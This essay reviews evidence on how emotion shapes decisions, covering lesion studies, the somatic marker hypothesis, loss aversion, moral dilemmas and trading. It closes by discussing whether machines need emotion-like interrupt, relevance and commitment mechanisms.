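Studying people whose brains receive fewer bodily signals is a more direct test of whether those signals guide choices. North and O'Carroll (2001) gave the card game to people whose spinal cords had been severed in the neck, at the sixth cervical vertebra. The injury blocks much of the information that travels from the body to the brain. Dunn and colleagues report that these people played as well as healthy volunteers.

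Heims and colleagues (2004) studied six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that control automatic functions such as heart rate and sweating. Their bodies no longer produce the normal automatic responses, so if the game depends on those responses, the patients should have had great difficulty with it. They chose from the good decks more often than the comparison group did. This difference was significant and opposite to the predicted one, so the result can't be explained by a small study failing to detect a difference.

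Two other studies are more favourable to Damasio but are weaker evidence. In one, twenty people with peripheral neuropathy, a kind of nerve damage that reduces feedback to the brain, were mildly impaired at the game. When Dunn and colleagues wrote their review, the researchers had published this result only in conference abstracts. In the other study, patients with epilepsy played the game with and without electrical stimulation of the vagus nerve, which carries signals from the internal organs to the brain. They improved during the game with stimulation and got worse without it, but their overall scores were no different.

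Damasio's hypothesis can accommodate the negative results in two ways. First, no patient loses all bodily signals. People with spinal injuries still receive signals from the face and from hormones in the blood, and people with autonomic failure still receive signals from their muscles. Second, people who have lived with an injury for years may have come to rely on bodily states simulated through the as-if loop.

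These are reasonable suggestions, but together they make the hypothesis very difficult to refute. Dunn and colleagues point out that an experimenter can hardly block every route from the body and the simulation as well. The scans of patients with autonomic failure also count against the as-if explanation. Fifteen such patients had less grey matter in the insula and anterior cingulate, two areas that help the brain represent the state of the body. If the disease affects both the body loop and the as-if loop, some impairment should have appeared.

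The hypothesis would be easier to test if it specified when each loop operates. Bechara proposed in 2004 that the body loop operates when outcomes are uncertain and the as-if loop when they are predictable. Outcomes in the card game are uncertain, so on this version players should be using the body loop, and the as-if loop cannot explain the results.

If the as-if loop explains these results, a person can choose well in this game without most of the usual bodily signals. That would weaken the stakes claim, at least where it rests on these studies, because the useful part of a marker would be something the brain computes. But the people in these studies had all lived for years with working bodies before their injury or disease, so their brains may have already learned what to simulate. The results don't show that someone could learn this without ever having had a body.

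### The patients still had emotions

*Irrational Economic Decision-Making after Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage* (Koenigs and Tranel, 2007) reports a result that conflicts with the many popular accounts that describe people like EVR as having intelligence without emotion. The study used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money, such as $10, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing.

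Someone who cared only about money would accept $1 rather than nothing. Many people refuse such offers, apparently because the unfairness angers them. If vmPFC damage had made the patients unemotional, they should have accepted more of these offers than other people did, but they refused more.

The patients may have felt anger that they could not control, which would fit the irritability of many people with this damage. Or the money may have influenced them less than it should have, so that an ordinary amount of anger outweighed it. Either way, they made financially worse decisions even though they were apparently acting on an emotion.

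The ultimatum game does not refute Damasio's own claim, which is narrower than the popular one and concerns reactions to imagined outcomes. The insulting offer is happening now, while the patient has to imagine having the money. The hypothesis can therefore explain why the patient acts on anger rather than taking the money, although this was not the obvious prediction.

Dunn and colleagues note that the patients' weak reaction to disturbing pictures grew stronger when experimenters told them to look carefully. This suggests that apathy may be part of the problem. Someone who doesn't care enough about a game to concentrate on it might both sweat less and choose badly, without one causing the other.

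A patient known as RMB, whom Naccache and colleagues described in 2005, is a more direct problem for Damasio. RMB had damage to the inner part of the left frontal lobe, including some of the area just above the eye socket, and played the card game badly, but had normal feelings and bodily responses when looking at emotional pictures. Dunn and colleagues take this to show that a person can fail the game with intact emotional signals. This slightly overstates the evidence, because reacting to a picture is not the same as reacting to the thought of a future loss, and RMB is only one person. Still, the patients' failure to react to such pictures was one of the main reasons for linking emotion to their decisions, and RMB played badly without that failure.

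### What does the sweating measure?

The remaining support for somatic markers comes from healthy players, whose skin conductance responses are larger before they choose from the bad decks, A and B. If these responses are warnings, it is odd that they are largest when they fail to prevent a bad choice. Dunn and colleagues observe that one could as easily conclude that stronger markers lead to worse choices.

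Players might also sweat more before choosing from decks A and B because more money is at stake, not because the decks are bad. Both decks have larger wins and larger losses than C and D. Tomb and colleagues (2002) tested this by redesigning the game so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players still preferred the good decks, but they sweated more before choosing from those. Damasio and his colleagues replied that a somatic marker can be positive as well as negative. However, a skin response looks much the same whether a person is frightened or excited, so the player would need some other bodily signal to tell which it is. Maia and McClelland point out that the Iowa researchers had not found one.

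Some people also learn the game without the responses. Crone and colleagues (2004) gave a modified version to 96 students and divided them into thirds by how well they played. Only the best third sweated more before choosing from the bad decks, but the middle third also learned to choose well.

*Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 20 such studies, with 1,364 healthy participants. In the 15 studies that allowed the comparison, players with stronger anticipatory skin responses tended to do better. The correlation was 0.22, which when squared means that the responses account for about 5 per cent of the variation in performance. Eight studies compared responses before good and bad decks, and there the effect was only 0.10, or about 1 per cent.

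Even these figures may be too high. Simonovic and colleagues think publication bias is likely, meaning that studies that found an effect were more likely to be published. Only four of the 20 studies reported using a standard procedure for measuring skin conductance, and none reported calculating in advance how many participants it needed.

There is also a statistical reason to doubt that the larger correlation supports Damasio. Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, explain that researchers usually average each player's skin responses over all 100 cards and compare the averages with the players' scores. This shows whether people who sweat more play better, but the hypothesis is about what happens within one person from one card to the next.

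Suppose Ana's average response is 0.6 units and Ben's is 0.2, and Ana plays better. Ana may simply be paying more attention, since people who are absorbed in a task tend to sweat more. To test the hypothesis, we have to look at Ana's departures from her own average. If her response before one choice is 0.9, her departure is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and we need to find out whether departures like this change which deck she takes next. Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues propose a statistical model that estimates the effect of a person's average separately from the effect of these departures. The two effects can even have opposite signs, so we can't tell from the correlation of 0.22 whether a response before a particular choice influenced it.

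Newer experiments have not clarified the skin data. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reports two studies that measured players' sweating after wins and losses. In the first, players sweated more after losses, as the hypothesis predicts, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far into the game the player was. In the second, players sweated more after wins.

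### The vmPFC as a place for comparing values

According to a rival account, the vmPFC compares how much the available options are worth to the person at that moment, and the bad decisions came from damage to this ability rather than from missing emotional signals. Choosing between a concert and a quiet evening at home, for instance, requires comparing two very different things on a common scale. A person with vmPFC damage might know all the facts about both and still be unable to rank them reliably.

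Maia, following Rolls, describes how this could work in the brain. The vmPFC sends signals along two routes. One goes to the brain stem and the hypothalamus, which control sweating and heart rate. The other goes directly to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions. Rolls argues that the direct route is more likely to guide choice, because sending a signal out to the body and then reading it back would be slow and unreliable. Damage to the parts of the striatum that receive this input also makes it harder to reverse a preference.

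On this account, a healthy player considering deck A has already judged it to be worth less than deck C. That judgement guides the player's choice through one route, to the striatum, and causes sweating through the other. Damage to the vmPFC stops both effects, so the patients choose badly and do not sweat, but the lack of sweating does not affect their choices. The account also explains why people with spinal injuries or autonomic failure can play well, since the route to the striatum doesn't pass through the body.

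The value account and Damasio's account make different predictions about simple choices. Damasio expects the loss of markers to do little harm to them, but if the vmPFC compares values in general, damage to it should disturb even trivial preferences that involve no risk or uncertainty. Fellows and Farah reported this effect in 2007. They asked people which they preferred from pairs of foods, famous people or colours, and patients with vmPFC damage contradicted themselves more often than others did, for example by preferring A to B and B to C but then C to A. Choosing consistently between colours doesn't seem to require a gut feeling about a future loss.

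Some of the everyday evidence also fits this explanation. The patients who kept choosing foods they had already eaten their fill of seem to have relied on how much they had valued the food earlier. In the card game, a mathematical analysis found that patients' choices depended mostly on the latest result rather than on all the results so far, as one would expect if their estimates of value were unstable.

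The two accounts are closer than they first appear, because an emotion is one way a brain can register that something is good or bad for the person. When Bechara and colleagues call the signal for stopping an old habit "emotive", they may be describing the same signal that others call a value. If every signal of value counts as an emotion, then a loss of emotion did harm the patients' decisions, but only because of how the word is defined. The accounts do differ if an emotion has to include changes in the body, because a signal that goes straight from the vmPFC to the striatum could alter a choice without them. If the signal works that way, a machine would still need some way to rank its options, but EVR's case would no longer be evidence that the ranking has to involve a body.

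An experiment could separate the two accounts by interrupting one route and leaving the other intact. If people lost their bodily responses and still chose well, the value account would be right about those choices, whereas if they chose badly, Damasio would be right. Maia cites similar work on the amygdala, another structure involved in emotion. It showed that one part produces automatic fear responses and another guides learned actions, and that damage to either part can leave the other's function intact. He expects the vmPFC to divide in the same way, but when he wrote, nobody had done the experiment there. Studying patients rarely settles the question because their injuries are seldom confined to one small area.

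## When does weaker emotion make human decisions better, and when worse?

Patients who do badly in the Iowa card game can do better than healthy people at other tasks. Damasio described a patient with vmPFC damage driving on an icy road. Other drivers panicked when they reached a patch of ice, hit the brakes and skidded. The patient remembered that braking was wrong, felt no fear, and drove gently across. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, Shiv, Loewenstein, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) retell this story and test whether weak emotional reactions can also help people make money.

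### A gamble that healthy people abandon

Each participant received $20 of play money, which they could exchange at the end for a gift certificate. In each of 20 rounds they chose whether to keep $1 or invest it. If they invested, the experimenter took the dollar and tossed a coin. Heads paid nothing and tails paid $2.50, so investing returned $1.25 on average, compared with $1 for not investing. Someone who invested every time had only about a 13 per cent chance of finishing with less than $20.

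Fifteen of the participants had damage to brain areas involved in emotion. Eight had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex (which overlaps with the vmPFC), three to the amygdala on both sides, and four to the right insula or the cortex that senses the body. All 15 did badly on the Iowa Gambling Task. Shiv and colleagues compared them with 19 healthy people and with seven patients with damage to a part of the frontal lobes not involved in emotion.

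| | Damage to emotion-related areas | Healthy people | Damage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which they invested | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Investment after a loss | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| Investment after a win | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Average final amount | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |

All three groups invested in most of the early rounds. The healthy people and the patients with damage elsewhere then became more cautious, especially after a loss, although one coin toss does not affect the next. The patients with damage to emotion-related areas invested about as often after a loss as after a win.

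How much money each group finished with is less informative than how often it invested, because the money also depends on luck. Each investment adds 25 cents on average, so the healthy group, which invested in 57.6 per cent of the 20 rounds, should have finished with about $22.88, and the patients, who invested in 83.7 per cent, with about $24.19. The patients' better choices explain about $1.30 of their $2.90 lead, and luck explains the rest. The patients with damage elsewhere were unlucky, because they invested slightly more often than the healthy group but finished with less.

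The experiment also doesn't show whether the emotionally impaired patients judged the gamble better or would have accepted almost any gamble. Investing was always the right choice, so someone who took every risk without thinking would have done very well. A version in which tails paid only $1.50 would have distinguished between the two explanations, because investing would then have been worth 75 cents on average and a good judge would have kept the dollar.

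### Loss aversion

People who turn down favourable gambles often do so because of loss aversion, which means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Caltech gives the example of an even chance of winning $20 or losing $15, which most people refuse. A simple formula shows why:

value of the gamble = 0.5 × gain − 0.5 × λ × loss

Here λ (lambda) is the weight a person gives to losses relative to gains. Someone with a λ of 1 weighs them equally and values the gamble at $10 − $7.50 = $2.50, so they accept it. Someone with a λ of 2 values it at $10 − $15 = −$5 and refuses, as will anyone with a λ above about 1.33.

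De Martino, Camerer and Adolphs (2010) offered gambles like this to two people with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain. Both accepted risky gambles much more often than people of the same age and education, and neither showed loss aversion. But they still responded normally to the size of the rewards, so they were not accepting everything. This makes it more plausible that Shiv's patients also did well because losses troubled them less.

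Damage to the amygdala doesn't necessarily make people more rational in general. In *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010) tested two patients with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare condition that had destroyed the amygdala on both sides of their brains. The study looked for the framing effect, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same outcome is described as a gain or a loss. For example, someone given $50 may prefer a sure option to a gamble when the sure option is described as "keep $20", but not when it is described as "lose $30". The patients gambled more than other people, but the wording still influenced their choices.

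Brain scans of healthy people don't clearly show the amygdala's role either. Canessa and Motterlini (2013), in *The Functional and Structural Neural Basis of Individual Differences in Loss Aversion*, note that an earlier scanning study linked loss aversion to the brain's reward areas and found no involvement of the amygdala or insula. They contrast this with De Martino's patients, and with evidence that people who deliberately calm their emotions are less loss-averse and have a weaker amygdala response to losses. *Deciding for Future Selves Reduces Loss Aversion* describes the question as still debated.

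### S.M., who did not avoid danger

Caution that loses money in a coin game may save someone's life elsewhere. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes a 44-year-old woman known as S.M., whose amygdala was damaged on both sides but whose intelligence, memory and language were normal. She had told the researchers for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them, so they took her to an exotic pet shop.

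S.M. went straight to the snakes. She held one for more than three minutes, stroked its scales and touched its tongue, and never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. She asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger snakes, though an employee kept telling her they were not safe, and someone had to stop her from touching a tarantula. When the researchers asked why she wanted to touch an animal she knew was dangerous, she said she was curious. They later learned that she had behaved in much the same way with a large snake outdoors, so feeling protected in the shop may not explain her behavior.

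They also took her to a haunted house, where she led a group of strangers through the dark corridors. She laughed at the actors dressed as monsters and frightened one with a poke in the head. Frightening films entertained her but did not scare her. Other films made her laugh or cry out in disgust, and she reported feeling emotions such as anger and sadness, so her problem was mostly limited to fear.

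S.M. had been held up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, nearly killed by domestic violence, and explicitly threatened with death more than once. Police reports support her account. Feinstein and colleagues think her difficulty noticing threats and learning to avoid them probably contributed to this history. But she also lived in a poor area with a lot of crime, and the study did not compare her with her neighbours, so we can't say how many of these encounters fear would have prevented. Her behaviour with the snakes is better evidence because the researchers observed it directly and it didn't depend on other people's reasons for attacking her.

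Feinstein and colleagues suggest that S.M.'s brain damage may have one benefit, protection from post-traumatic stress disorder, and they cite a study of war veterans with amygdala damage that supports this. S.M. was upset and angry about what had happened to her, but two psychologists who interviewed her without knowing about her condition thought she was resilient, even heroic.

### The carbon dioxide experiment

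In *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues (2013) asked three patients with amygdala damage on both sides of the brain to inhale air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. All three had panic attacks, including S.M., whose case had for some years seemed to show that a person without an amygdala could not be afraid.

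According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013), the patients took one deep breath, gasped, became distressed and tried to pull off their masks, and their hearts raced. They said afterwards that the sensations were completely new to them, and called them "panic". John Wemmie, one of the researchers, was surprised because he had found that in mice the amygdala detects carbon dioxide and produces fear. But the 2011 paper had predicted that danger signals from inside the body would cause fear through the brain stem instead.

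So S.M. could still feel fear, but seeing a snake or a knife did not frighten her. Science News' *Nothing to fear but suffocation* reports Feinstein's suggestion that the need for air may depend on a more basic alarm system than the amygdala. That system responds when the body is already in trouble. It would not help S.M. avoid an armed robber, because nothing is wrong with her body until he attacks. She would have to react to what she sees and what might happen next.

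### Harming one person to save several

Fear and loss aversion mostly concern what might happen to oneself, but weaker emotion can also change how people decide what to do to others. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) gave 50 imaginary scenarios to six patients with vmPFC damage, 12 with brain damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people. The six vmPFC patients had abnormally weak skin responses to emotional pictures. Judging by interviews and family reports, empathy and guilt were severely impaired in five of them and less so in the sixth.

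Of the 50 scenarios, 18 had no moral content and 11 involved what the researchers called impersonal harm, such as turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The other 21 involved personal harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar from hitting five people. A separate group of healthy people rated the personal actions as more emotional than the impersonal ones (5.9 versus 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7).

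The three groups answered the non-moral and impersonal scenarios alike. The vmPFC patients were more willing to do the harm in the personal scenarios, but only in the 13 that the researchers classed as high-conflict because healthy people took longer over them and disagreed about the answer. One example was smothering a baby to save a number of people. The patients' odds of saying yes to these 13 scenarios were 4.7 times those of healthy people. If a healthy person had a 50 per cent chance of saying yes, a patient would have a chance of about 82 per cent.

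In the other eight personal scenarios, such as abandoning a baby to avoid having to care for it, every vmPFC patient said no, as nearly everyone else did. So the patients hadn't lost all sense of what is wrong. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that they still knew two rules, not to harm people and to do the most good overall. When both rules supported the same choice, the patients answered like everyone else. When the rules conflicted, other people's horror at the act often decided their answer, but the patients felt little horror and more often chose to do the most good.

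### Were the patients' moral judgements better?

Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most total welfare. A utilitarian could say that the patients judged better than healthy people, whose horror kept them from saving more lives. On this view, the patients resemble the driver on the ice, who did the right thing because panic didn't interfere.

However, a person might agree to push someone off a bridge because they care a great deal about the five people on the track, or because they don't much mind pushing someone. The test can't distinguish these reasons because it counts every yes in a high-conflict scenario as utilitarian. The patients' poor empathy makes the second reason more likely. Utilitarianism requires people to care about everyone's welfare equally, and nothing in the study suggests that the patients cared more than others about the five. To test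 whether they did, researchers would need to ask them to give up something of their own for strangers.

The patients rejected the harmful acts in the eight easier scenarios, which suggests that they had some objection to harm, but they may have done so because they knew that people disapprove of such acts. Participants were also asked what they would do ("Would you … in order to …?"), not whether the act was right, so some may have been predicting their own behaviour.

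Koenigs and colleagues explain that vmPFC damage tends to weaken emotions that involve concern for others, such as compassion and guilt, while making anger harder to control when someone frustrates the patient directly. This would explain why patients from this group were calm about smothering a baby, while vmPFC patients in the ultimatum game angrily turned down unfair offers. If they are right, "less emotional" is a poor description of these patients. Someone who feels little guilt but a lot of anger is likely to make worse decisions about other people than someone who feels little of either.

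### Knowing what is wrong and caring about it

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves shallow emotions, little guilt or empathy, and persistent disregard for other people. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether psychopathic people fail to understand morality or understand it and don't care. In *A cognitive developmental approach to morality*, Blair (1995) asked psychopathic offenders and other offenders about moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people think hitting would be wrong even if no rule forbade it, but talking in class would not. The psychopathic offenders distinguished less between the two than the other offenders did, which suggested that they did not properly understand moral rules.

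But a prisoner who wants to make a good impression may call everything very wrong. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, removed this incentive by telling offenders how many of the acts on a list were moral wrongs and asking them to pick those out. Offenders with high overall scores for psychopathy did about as well as the others. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, used dilemmas like those of Koenigs and colleagues and found that psychopathic offenders gave much the same answers as healthy people. The study tested whether psychopathic people know right from wrong, but the claim that they don't care is an inference from how they behave.

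In *Response to Hypothetical Social Scenarios in Individuals with Traumatic Brain Injury*, Gagnon, Henry and colleagues (2013) compared seven people with brain injuries who behaved inappropriately in everyday life with ten people with brain injuries who did not, and with 15 healthy people. Everyone read 12 short social scenarios and rated how likely they would be to behave in a certain way, and how likely that behaviour was to make someone angry or leave them embarrassed.

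The seven patients expected as much anger and embarrassment as the other two groups did, but were more likely to say that they would behave badly anyway. In the other groups, people who expected worse reactions were less inclined to behave badly. The patients showed no significant relationship of this kind. We would expect this if they knew the consequences but gave them little weight, though with only seven people a real relationship could easily go undetected.

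Some people with this sort of problem don't know what they are doing wrong. Gagnon and colleagues also describe J.S., a patient who became aggressive and callous after orbitofrontal damage. He had trouble recognising angry and disgusted faces, working out when a character in a story would be embarrassed, and identifying which behaviour broke a social rule. Teaching J.S. the rules might have helped him a little, but it would presumably be less helpful to people who can already predict that others will be angry.

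### Emotions left over from something else

Emotions unrelated to a decision can also distort it. Lerner and colleagues' review discusses an experiment in which people watched film clips and then set prices for an unrelated object, with real money at stake. People normally demand more to sell something they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Disgust lowered both prices and removed this effect. Sadness lowered the price at which people would sell but raised the value they put on getting the object, so a sad person would tend to sell too cheaply and pay too much.

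Both emotions are unpleasant, so it isn't enough to know whether someone is in a good or bad mood. Personality may matter too. In *Emotion-induced loss aversion and striatal-amygdala coupling in low-anxious individuals* (2015), Charpentier, De Martino and colleagues showed people emotional or neutral images before they chose whether to gamble. The emotional images increased loss aversion, but only in people who were not generally anxious.

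Some well-known findings about incidental emotion have not been confirmed by later research. When Koenigs and colleagues wrote their paper, one argument for the role of emotion in moral judgement came from an experiment in which disgust produced by hypnosis made people judge others more severely. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined the available studies and found a very small effect, which disappeared after correcting for publication bias. For *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* (Ghelfi and colleagues, 2020), 11 laboratories repeated an experiment in which people judged moral wrongs after a disgusting drink, and found that the drink had no meaningful effect. The price experiment suggests that incidental emotion can still affect decisions, but a brief unpleasant experience may change moral judgements very little.

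Integral emotions, which the decision itself causes, can make decisions worse, so distinguishing them from incidental emotions is not enough to tell whether an emotion will help. The worry that harmed healthy people's decisions in Shiv's experiment came from the game they were playing. Excitement about an investment can also mislead people. *Influence of affect on beliefs preferences and financial decisions* finds that excitement makes people take more risks and feel more confident about evaluating investments, while anxiety has the opposite effects. People also protect a good mood by ignoring information that contradicts their earlier choices.

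Very strong emotions cause particular trouble for some people. Psychologists call the tendency to act rashly when extremely upset or happy "urgency", and they have linked it to heavy drinking, gambling and binge eating. Fisher-Fox, Prestigiacomo and Cyders (2024), in *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories*, consider whether incidental emotions could explain this rashness, which would allow integral emotions to remain a good guide. They find the idea possible but not well tested. There is better evidence that people differ in how they respond to their emotions and how well they regulate them. A moderate fear of losing money might make one person read a contract more carefully and another sell everything in a panic.

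### Traders who can feel their heartbeat

After the investment experiment, Bechara suggested that successful investors might be "functional psychopaths", who either control their emotions unusually well or feel them less intensely. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Baba Shiv* reports this remark and Shiv's warning that emotions are not bad overall and that losing them harms people's lives. The experiment did not study callousness, so it does not support calling these investors psychopaths.

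In *Interoceptive Ability Predicts Survival on a London Trading Floor*, Kandasamy and colleagues (2016) asked 18 traders at a London hedge fund to count their own heartbeats without taking their pulse. The traders were more accurate than a comparison group of non-traders, and the more accurate traders made more money and had lasted longer in the business. This seems to be evidence against the view that bodily reactions only get in the way of investment decisions.

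The study had only 18 traders and did not manipulate how well they sensed their heartbeats, so it cannot show that this ability helped them trade. Years of stressful trading may have taught the survivors to notice their heartbeats, or some other quality, such as concentration, may have helped with both trading and the counting test. The test can also overstate how well people sense their heartbeats. Someone who knows that their heart usually beats about 70 times a minute can count 30 seconds in their head, answer 35, and appear to have felt every beat.

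Even if the finding is right, it doesn't contradict Shiv's, because noticing a bodily reaction is different from having a strong one or obeying it. A good trader might notice her heart speeding up, recheck a position because of it, and still decide to keep it. Professional traders also bet on price changes whose odds nobody can state, while Shiv's participants bet on a coin toss with known odds.

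*Emotions and Cognition in Financial Decision-Making* describes a study by Hinvest and colleagues, who recorded skin responses from non-professional investors as they traded in a complex simulation. The effect of emotions that came before a decision depended on what the stock market was doing, and overall these emotions neither helped nor harmed performance.

### Which features of a task matter?

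Shiv and colleagues suggested that the difference between their game and the Iowa Gambling Task might be that their players knew the odds. Emotion might improve decisions when people have to learn the odds from experience and make them worse when people already know the odds. But *How Neurobiology Elucidates the Role of Emotions in Financial Decision-Making* notes that the bad decks in the Iowa game are also the riskier ones, so cautious players do better. In Shiv's game, caution costs players money because the risky choice is the good one.

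Two other experiments help to separate these explanations. Brand, Labudda and Markowitsch (2006) discuss a dice game in which players know the odds but the risky bets lose money over time. People with amygdala damage took more risks and did worse. The vmPFC patients also played badly in the reversed version of the Iowa game, where players had to learn the odds and the bolder choice was better.

| | Taking the bolder option pays | Caution pays |
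|---|---|---|
| Players know the odds | Shiv's investment game: patients did better | Dice game: patients did worse |
| Players must learn the odds | Reversed Iowa game: patients did worse | Original Iowa game: patients did worse |

The patients therefore came out ahead only when they knew the odds and the risk was worth taking. This comparison is rough, because the patients in different experiments had damage in different places, and the failures in the Iowa games may have more to do with trouble giving up a first preference than with emotion. But it fits the idea that weaker fear of loss makes people bolder, which helps only when the gamble is good.

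One round of Shiv's game has a 50 per cent chance of losing money, but 20 rounds together have only a 13 per cent chance of an overall loss. People who think about each round separately find the gamble frightening every time. Shiv and colleagues call this myopic loss aversion, and economists have used it to explain why many people buy bonds even though stocks have historically paid much more. Investors who worry less about daily losses may therefore be better off.

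That works only if a loss leaves the person able to continue. Suppose a player had to stake everything they owned on each of the 20 tosses, with the same odds and the same payout of two and a half times the stake. Each toss would still be favourable on average, but the player would have to win all 20 to have anything left, and the chance of that is less than one in a million. EVR's bankruptcy and S.M.'s encounters with armed people were more like this than like losing a dollar. It can be sensible to fear such risks more than their average outcome justifies.

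It also matters whether a decision involves other people, because they react to what someone does, unlike a coin toss. A person who feels no embarrassment or guilt has one less reason not to offend a colleague or cheat a friend, even if they can predict the result. But anger is also a social emotion, and it can lose people money. Refusing $1 out of $10 because the offer is insulting costs $1 if the two players will never meet again. If they will divide money every week, the refusal may be worth it, since the other player could learn to offer $4.

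## What job does emotion do in a decision, and can a computation do it?

Damasio thought that emotion helps decisions by marking options as good or bad before a person reasons about them. Other researchers have proposed that emotion interrupts what someone is doing, limits what they think about, or holds them to their promises and threats. A machine might need a mechanism for each of these jobs even if it feels nothing, and some of these mechanisms are much easier to build than others.

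### Interrupting one goal for a more urgent one

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that computer programs pursued a single goal and that emotion played no part in their thinking. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, accepted that this was true of existing programs but thought theorists could fix it. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), he worked out what a mind with many needs would require if it could attend to only a few things at once.

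Such a mind can put its goals in a queue. Someone who gets hungry while writing a letter can finish the letter and then eat, as long as hunger begins well before starvation. But a pedestrian who sees a car coming towards her has to interrupt her conversation to get out of the way.

Simon argued that survival requires an interrupt system, a part of the mind that monitors for urgent conditions during other activity and can stop that activity to start another. The interruption can come from a sudden noise or movement, a bodily shortage, or a memory that makes the person anxious. Simon proposed that the drive to meet a bodily need grows with the hours since the person last met it, and interrupts once it passes a threshold. Drives grow faster for things the body can store less of, which is why thirst becomes urgent sooner than hunger.

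In Simon's view, much of what people call emotion is this system at work. This would explain why emotion fades with practice. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while an experienced cyclist can talk and balance at the same time. It would also explain why other people provoke so much emotion, since they are important to us and hard to predict. The system can also fail if an alarm is very intense and doesn't stop, because it keeps interrupting the person's response to it, so they never escape or fix the problem.

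Simon treated the racing heart as a result of the interruption, not its cause. He cited evidence that animals still behave emotionally after losing most of the connections between the brain and the nerves that control automatic functions. If he was right, a machine needs a monitor and a way to switch tasks but does not need a heart.

Computers have had simple interrupts for decades, but deciding which events should trigger one is harder. Suppose an AI agent is copying a company's files when a warning arrives that the destination disk is failing. If its software reads messages only between steps, the agent may copy thousands more files to the failing disk before it gets the warning. If the software stops for every message, a calendar reminder can halt the job. Evolution and experience set the threshold for interruption in animals, but developers have to set it for an agent or train the agent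 to judge urgency. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) built on Simon's idea with a theory in which emotions arise when a person's goals conflict, as well as when the person is interrupted.

### Deciding what to ignore

The frame problem began in AI as a technical question about how a program can keep track of everything that an action leaves unchanged. Philosophers also use the name for a broader puzzle about how to pick out the relevant facts without considering all the others. When a cook's pan catches fire, she needs to recall where the lid is, but not most of the other things she knows, such as what the pan cost. How can she know that the price is irrelevant without first recalling it and checking? Daniel Dennett illustrated the difficulty with a robot that wastes time considering everything it knows while a bomb ticks beside it.

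In 1987 the philosopher Ronald de Sousa proposed that emotions solve this problem by making a few things stand out. Fear directs the cook's attention to the flames, the lid and the door, so she never considers the price. *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?* (Majeed, 2019) gives three reasons why reasoning alone could not do this. Checking each fact would take too much effort, it would take too long in an emergency, and the facts could also have infinitely many implications to check.

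De Sousa compared emotion to perception, which can be unaffected by what a person knows. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had illustrated this with an illusion in which two equal lines still look unequal after a person learns that they are the same length. De Sousa thought that emotions are temporarily unaffected by knowledge in a similar way. Majeed argues that emotions can pick out what matters while still drawing on knowledge. Dennett's robot, for instance, would need to remember where the exits are. A response that is unaffected by knowledge is faster, takes less processing, and can't be overridden by second thoughts, but for the same reason a person can remain terrified of a spider that they know is harmless.

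A more basic objection is that emotion may not solve the problem of identifying what matters, because the robot must already have picked out the bomb from the furniture before it can fear it. Animals can partly avoid this problem because evolution and learning have prepared them to react to certain sights and sounds without searching their memories. But most modern dangers, such as a clause in a contract, have no distinctive look or sound.

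*Quick and Smart?* (2006) suggests that an infinite mind without a body might manage well without emotions, while finite, embodied creatures need them because they have poor information and limited attention and computing power. Computers have these limits too, so a machine also needs a quick way to narrow its search, whether or not it has a body.

The philosopher William Seager, who develops de Sousa's proposal, thinks that problems of relevance severely constrain attempts to build machines with general intelligence. This worry is less convincing now that language models can answer a question about a pan fire without discussing the price of the pan. They learned what is relevant from text, without anyone first building emotion into them. Since emotional people wrote that text, the models may have learned the results of human emotion without having the emotion itself. Relevance can still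 be a problem for an AI agent, which may choose badly when it has to decide which of a company's million files to open.

### Keeping promises and carrying out threats

Taking offense at an offer of $1 and turning it down can benefit someone who will bargain with the same person again. The economist Robert Frank argued that such emotions can help even people who meet only once, provided that each knows what the other is like. His example, in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), is a person who blushes when lying. The blush is embarrassing at the time, but people are more willing to trust someone they know would blush.

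Suppose Rosa can put $100 into Sam's project, which will turn it into $300, and Sam promises to give her $150 of that. Once he has the money, he would be better off keeping it all. Rosa can foresee this, so she doesn't invest, and both miss a profit. Now suppose cheating Rosa would make Sam feel as bad as losing $200. Keeping everything would be worth $300 − $200 = $100 to him, which is less than the $150 he gets by keeping his promise. If Rosa knows this about Sam, she can invest safely, and she gains $50 and he gains $150.

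Anger can do the same for threats. Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that someone who will punish a cheat even when doing so harms them is less likely to be cheated. The disadvantage is that when a threat fails to deter anyone, the angry person carries it out. According to an article in Prospect, Frank opened his book with a massacre from the feud between the Hatfield and McCoy families.

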